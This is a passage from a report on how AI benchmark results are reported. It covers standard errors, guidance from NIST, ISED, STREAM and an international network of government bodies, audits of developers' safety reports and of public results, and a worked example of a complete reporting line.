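| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 | 15% | 4.5 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 100 | 5 | 5% | 3.4 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | 15% | 3.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 1 | 5% | 2.0 |
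| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | 1.6 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 3,000 | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |

The remaining 20% comes from a rating based on 91 office tasks and a measure of how often models make up answers. Science accounts for a quarter of the index but has only 110 tasks. Running the physics problems five times instead of once lowers their standard error from 7.9 points to 5.4, but no number of repeats could bring it below 4.6.

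With these weights, the eight rows give the whole index a standard error of about 1.1 points. If two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between their scores is also about 1.1 points. A lead of less than about two points is therefore weak evidence that the leading model would do better on new tasks of the same kind. The actual standard errors may be smaller for models that pass very few or nearly all of the tasks.

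Epoch AI repeats its tests more often. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and on a set of competition mathematics problems, and 8 times on an older mathematics test. The error bars on its main chart extend one standard error each way, while its capabilities index shows 90% intervals. A 90% interval extends about 1.6 standard errors each way, so a gap between two error bars on the chart is weaker evidence of a real difference than the same gap between two intervals on the index.

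The exclusions Epoch AI describes mostly concern whole models. For the benchmarks it runs itself, it tests only the chat versions of models it has access to, so a model that a developer uses only in-house has no result.

### What the guidance recommends

NIST's main document on this subject, AI 800-2, covers benchmark tests that software runs and grades automatically. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 as a first public draft, with comments due by March 31. NIST describes AI 800-2 as voluntary. Guidance that the US and other governments published jointly in July still referred readers to the draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

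Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft's reporting practices. The draft recommends a statistical analysis that accounts for both random variation in a model's answers and the choice of test items. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item along with the average, and lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. It also recommends that evaluators qualify their claims.

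Item results would be the most useful of these for incomplete comparisons, because a paired test needs them. But evaluators are only advised to "consider" publishing them.

The Princeton researchers tested 14 leading models in over 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They therefore asked NIST to also recommend reporting both the worst outcomes and the variation between runs on each task.

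The July guidance came from a group of ten members that includes the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* advises evaluators to:

- use a power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of items
- run several trials of each item
- report standard errors or intervals
- keep full logs, labelled to separate debugging runs from final ones
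- document any faults and consider rerunning the affected part of the test

The document's advice on faults is the closest it comes to a rule about excluded items, but it doesn't say how to score items that still have no result. It also doesn't tell evaluators to list every test they ran. It does advise recording discarded settings, and its glossary calls preregistration (agreeing on the experiments before collecting any data) best practice.

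One of the network's recommendations could create a coverage problem. It advises evaluators who adjust prompts to get the best from a model to keep the items they practise on separate from those they report, so that they don't fit their prompts to the test. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. But on a benchmark of 198 questions, scoring only a quarter of the items, about 50, raises the standard error of a 70% score from 3.3 to 6.5 percentage points.

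Two evaluators who each chose a random quarter of the questions would have only about 12 in common. The network adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items matters more. Comparisons would also benefit if evaluators published their splits and used the same ones.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), covers only reporting. It proposes a minimum set of information to share, including the evaluation's purpose, method, model settings, limitations and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends a confidence interval for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson formula.

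ISED then compares this model with one that scores 87, and concludes from their overlapping intervals that there may be no statistical reason to prefer either. The conclusion is correct in this case, because a lead of four questions would not be significant even in the most favourable paired test, but overlap is a poor test in general.

STREAM, a voluntary standard from 2025, covers reports on tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Its checklist includes the number of items, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and the results under other test conditions. Developers should also state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they decided this in advance. The checklist has no separate line for items that failed to run, so a developer could satisfy the item-count line by stating the benchmark's full size, without mentioning that some items are missing from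 the results.

None of these four documents is binding. The European Union comes closest to having a binding rule, because its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. Signing the accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is sound for the conditions tested), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (it can be repeated). These principles don't specify which denominator developers should use when they report a score.

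### What developers' safety reports contain

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, which they had helped write. For most evaluations, two of the researchers scored every criterion separately before all three settled disagreements. They then let the companies comment.

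For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum for at least one evaluation, and for eight of these, at least one report earned full credit. But the good practice was spread across different reports and evaluations. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. None of the reports included an example question, full details of how the developer elicited answers, or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions.

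All three developers reported scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, but they did not all use the same version, so readers could not compare scores across the reports by the test's name alone. OpenAI and Google used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, and asked models to pick one correct option. The test's makers recommend asking for all the correct options, which is harder. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 tied at 59%. When the test's makers tested both models their way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

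Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology result, unlike the other two, but it did not give human scores as they did. Intervals matter a good deal on tests this small. On a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge in Anthropic's report, a model that got about half the questions right would have a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 66%.

Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports available at the time, so the average developer was probably doing worse. The developers wrote these reports before STREAM came out, so the audit measures how far practice was from the standard rather than whether anyone broke it. The audit is also weak evidence about reports from late 2026.

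### What the public record contains

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that collects published results from leaderboards, testing software and other sources, matches the different names used for the same model or benchmark, and flags missing information. It covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

Those results covered 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, 1.4% of all possible combinations. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the covered combinations. For most scores, readers therefore can't use a second party's result to check for an unusual set of items or a favourable harness.

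Reuel and colleagues also checked whether each result came with the minimum settings needed to repeat it. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the entries. The limit on answer length was missing for 95.6%, and the randomness setting for 93.9%. For tests of agents, the two fields that describe the plan and limits of the evaluation were always empty.

For 180 combinations that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators' entries included an average of 16.6% of them.

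These numbers cover only what reached the database, which may be less than what was published. The software might have missed a setting that a developer stated in a footnote, and this is a particular concern for fields that are empty in every record. Still, readers who rely on public leaderboards may miss the same information, because scores often appear there without their footnotes.

In 94 of the 181 groups (52%) where different organizations had reported results on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance. If it means five percentage points, two single runs of the same model on the same 100 questions would differ by more than that about 39% of the time in Miller's example. On tests with thousands of questions, chance would be much less likely to produce a gap that large. Published scores therefore often disagree, but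 the 52% rate doesn't measure how often a real difference in the test is the cause.

Only 0.8% of safety results came solely from the developer, which is better than the 15.1% for agent benchmarks. But a result with only one outside report has no second report to check it against, and most outside results also omit the settings.

### Papers that introduce benchmarks

Developers who want to follow a benchmark's own rules sometimes find that the rules are incomplete. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older question-and-answer ones. A single auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for up to five kinds of information:

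| Information | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The agent papers' lower average is due to cost, failure breakdowns and the description of the benchmark itself. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness row, which applies only to agents, pulls it down, but their own scores contradict this, because the agent papers would average 0.36 without that row.

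They caution that a second auditor might raise or lower two or three scores. Moving three agent scores by half a point each would change the agent average by less than 0.04, so the gap would remain. The small sample and the choice of papers are greater limitations. The original SWE-bench paper scored only 0.20, but it came out before most of the software that people now use to run the test, so later reports of SWE-bench results could be much more complete.

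Moghadasi and Ghaderi use the term "silent subsetting" for running only part of a benchmark without saying so or without explaining the choice. They attribute it mainly to cost, since the full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks and a thorough run can cost thousands of dollars. They did not measure how often it happens. They found omissions but no false statements in the twelve papers, and concluded that software that records the details automatically would help more than stricter reviewers.

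### Cost, security and leaked questions

Cost can justify running fewer items, but it is a poor reason to leave out the number run, since an evaluator who has calculated a percentage already knows the denominator. Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide a template that lists the subset, the number of items, the grader's version and counts of time-outs and environment errors. Once a developer has added it to the harness, documenting each new run takes almost no work. Reuel and colleagues agree that forms people must fill in by hand have had little success, so they collect existing records instead, though this cannot recover counts that were never published.

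Security is a stronger objection, especially for tests about weapons or ways around safeguards. ISED recommends withholding dangerous questions and attack methods from the public while sharing more with governments and other trusted bodies. Under STREAM, a developer can get credit for a sensitive detail if an independent party has seen it and vouches for it. Reed and colleagues suggest the same solution for elicitation methods that developers may consider commercially valuable. A developer can still publish how many items it attempted, how many it excluded and how wide the interval is.

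The third worry is that published questions end up in training data, so that a high score may reflect memorization. ISED believes evaluators would have to withhold a large part of a test to reduce this risk substantially. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing one example question reveals little and helps readers understand a private test.

An evaluator can publish item results and keep the questions private, because a paired comparison needs only an item number and a pass or fail for each model. Epoch AI publishes full logs for most of its own tests, behind a barrier against automated collection, but for FrontierMath it publishes logs only for ten public problems.

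Independent testing on hidden questions avoids some of these trade-offs. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST planned to begin such a programme in summer 2026. NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the first phase has few datasets and tasks. Participation is voluntary, so the programme could produce trustworthy scores and still leave some results missing.

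### A worked reporting line

Suppose an evaluator runs model X on a coding benchmark of 500 tasks and ends up with results for 488. Another model, Y, has item results for all 500 from the same harness. A complete report could fit in a short paragraph:

> We ran model X on version 1.2 of the benchmark, with one trial per task. It attempted 488 of the 500 tasks and passed 366, or 75.0% (95% interval for similar tasks, 71.0% to 78.6%). We excluded 12 tasks, 8 because their environments would not build and 4 because a server fault still stopped them after three retries (task numbers attached). We counted six time-outs as failures. The worst-case bounds for all 500 tasks are 73.2% and 75.6%. On the 488 tasks shared with model Y, X passed 366 and Y passed 349, which gives X a lead of 3.5 points (95% interval, 0.2 to 6.7). Of these tasks, 41 were passed only by X and 24 only by Y. We tested one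 version of X and have reported every run.

Leaving out the six time-outs as well would have raised X's score to 75.9%, so the rule for them belongs in the line.

Suppose Y passed 355 of the full 500 tasks, and X passed 366 but was not run on some of them. X would still lead if it had failed every task it was not run on, so the missing tasks cannot explain its lead on this run. The evidence that X would also do better on new tasks is much weaker, because the interval for the lead nearly reaches zero. Readers could not learn either fact from a table that showed only the pass rates, 75.0% for X and 71.0% for Y.

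For a safety test, the line needs counts of failures and ungraded answers, such as "0 failures in 495 graded answers, 5 ungraded". It should also give the upper bound on the failure rate twice, once without the ungraded answers and once with all of them counted as harmful. The evaluator could narrow the gap between the two bounds by having a person read the five ungraded answers.
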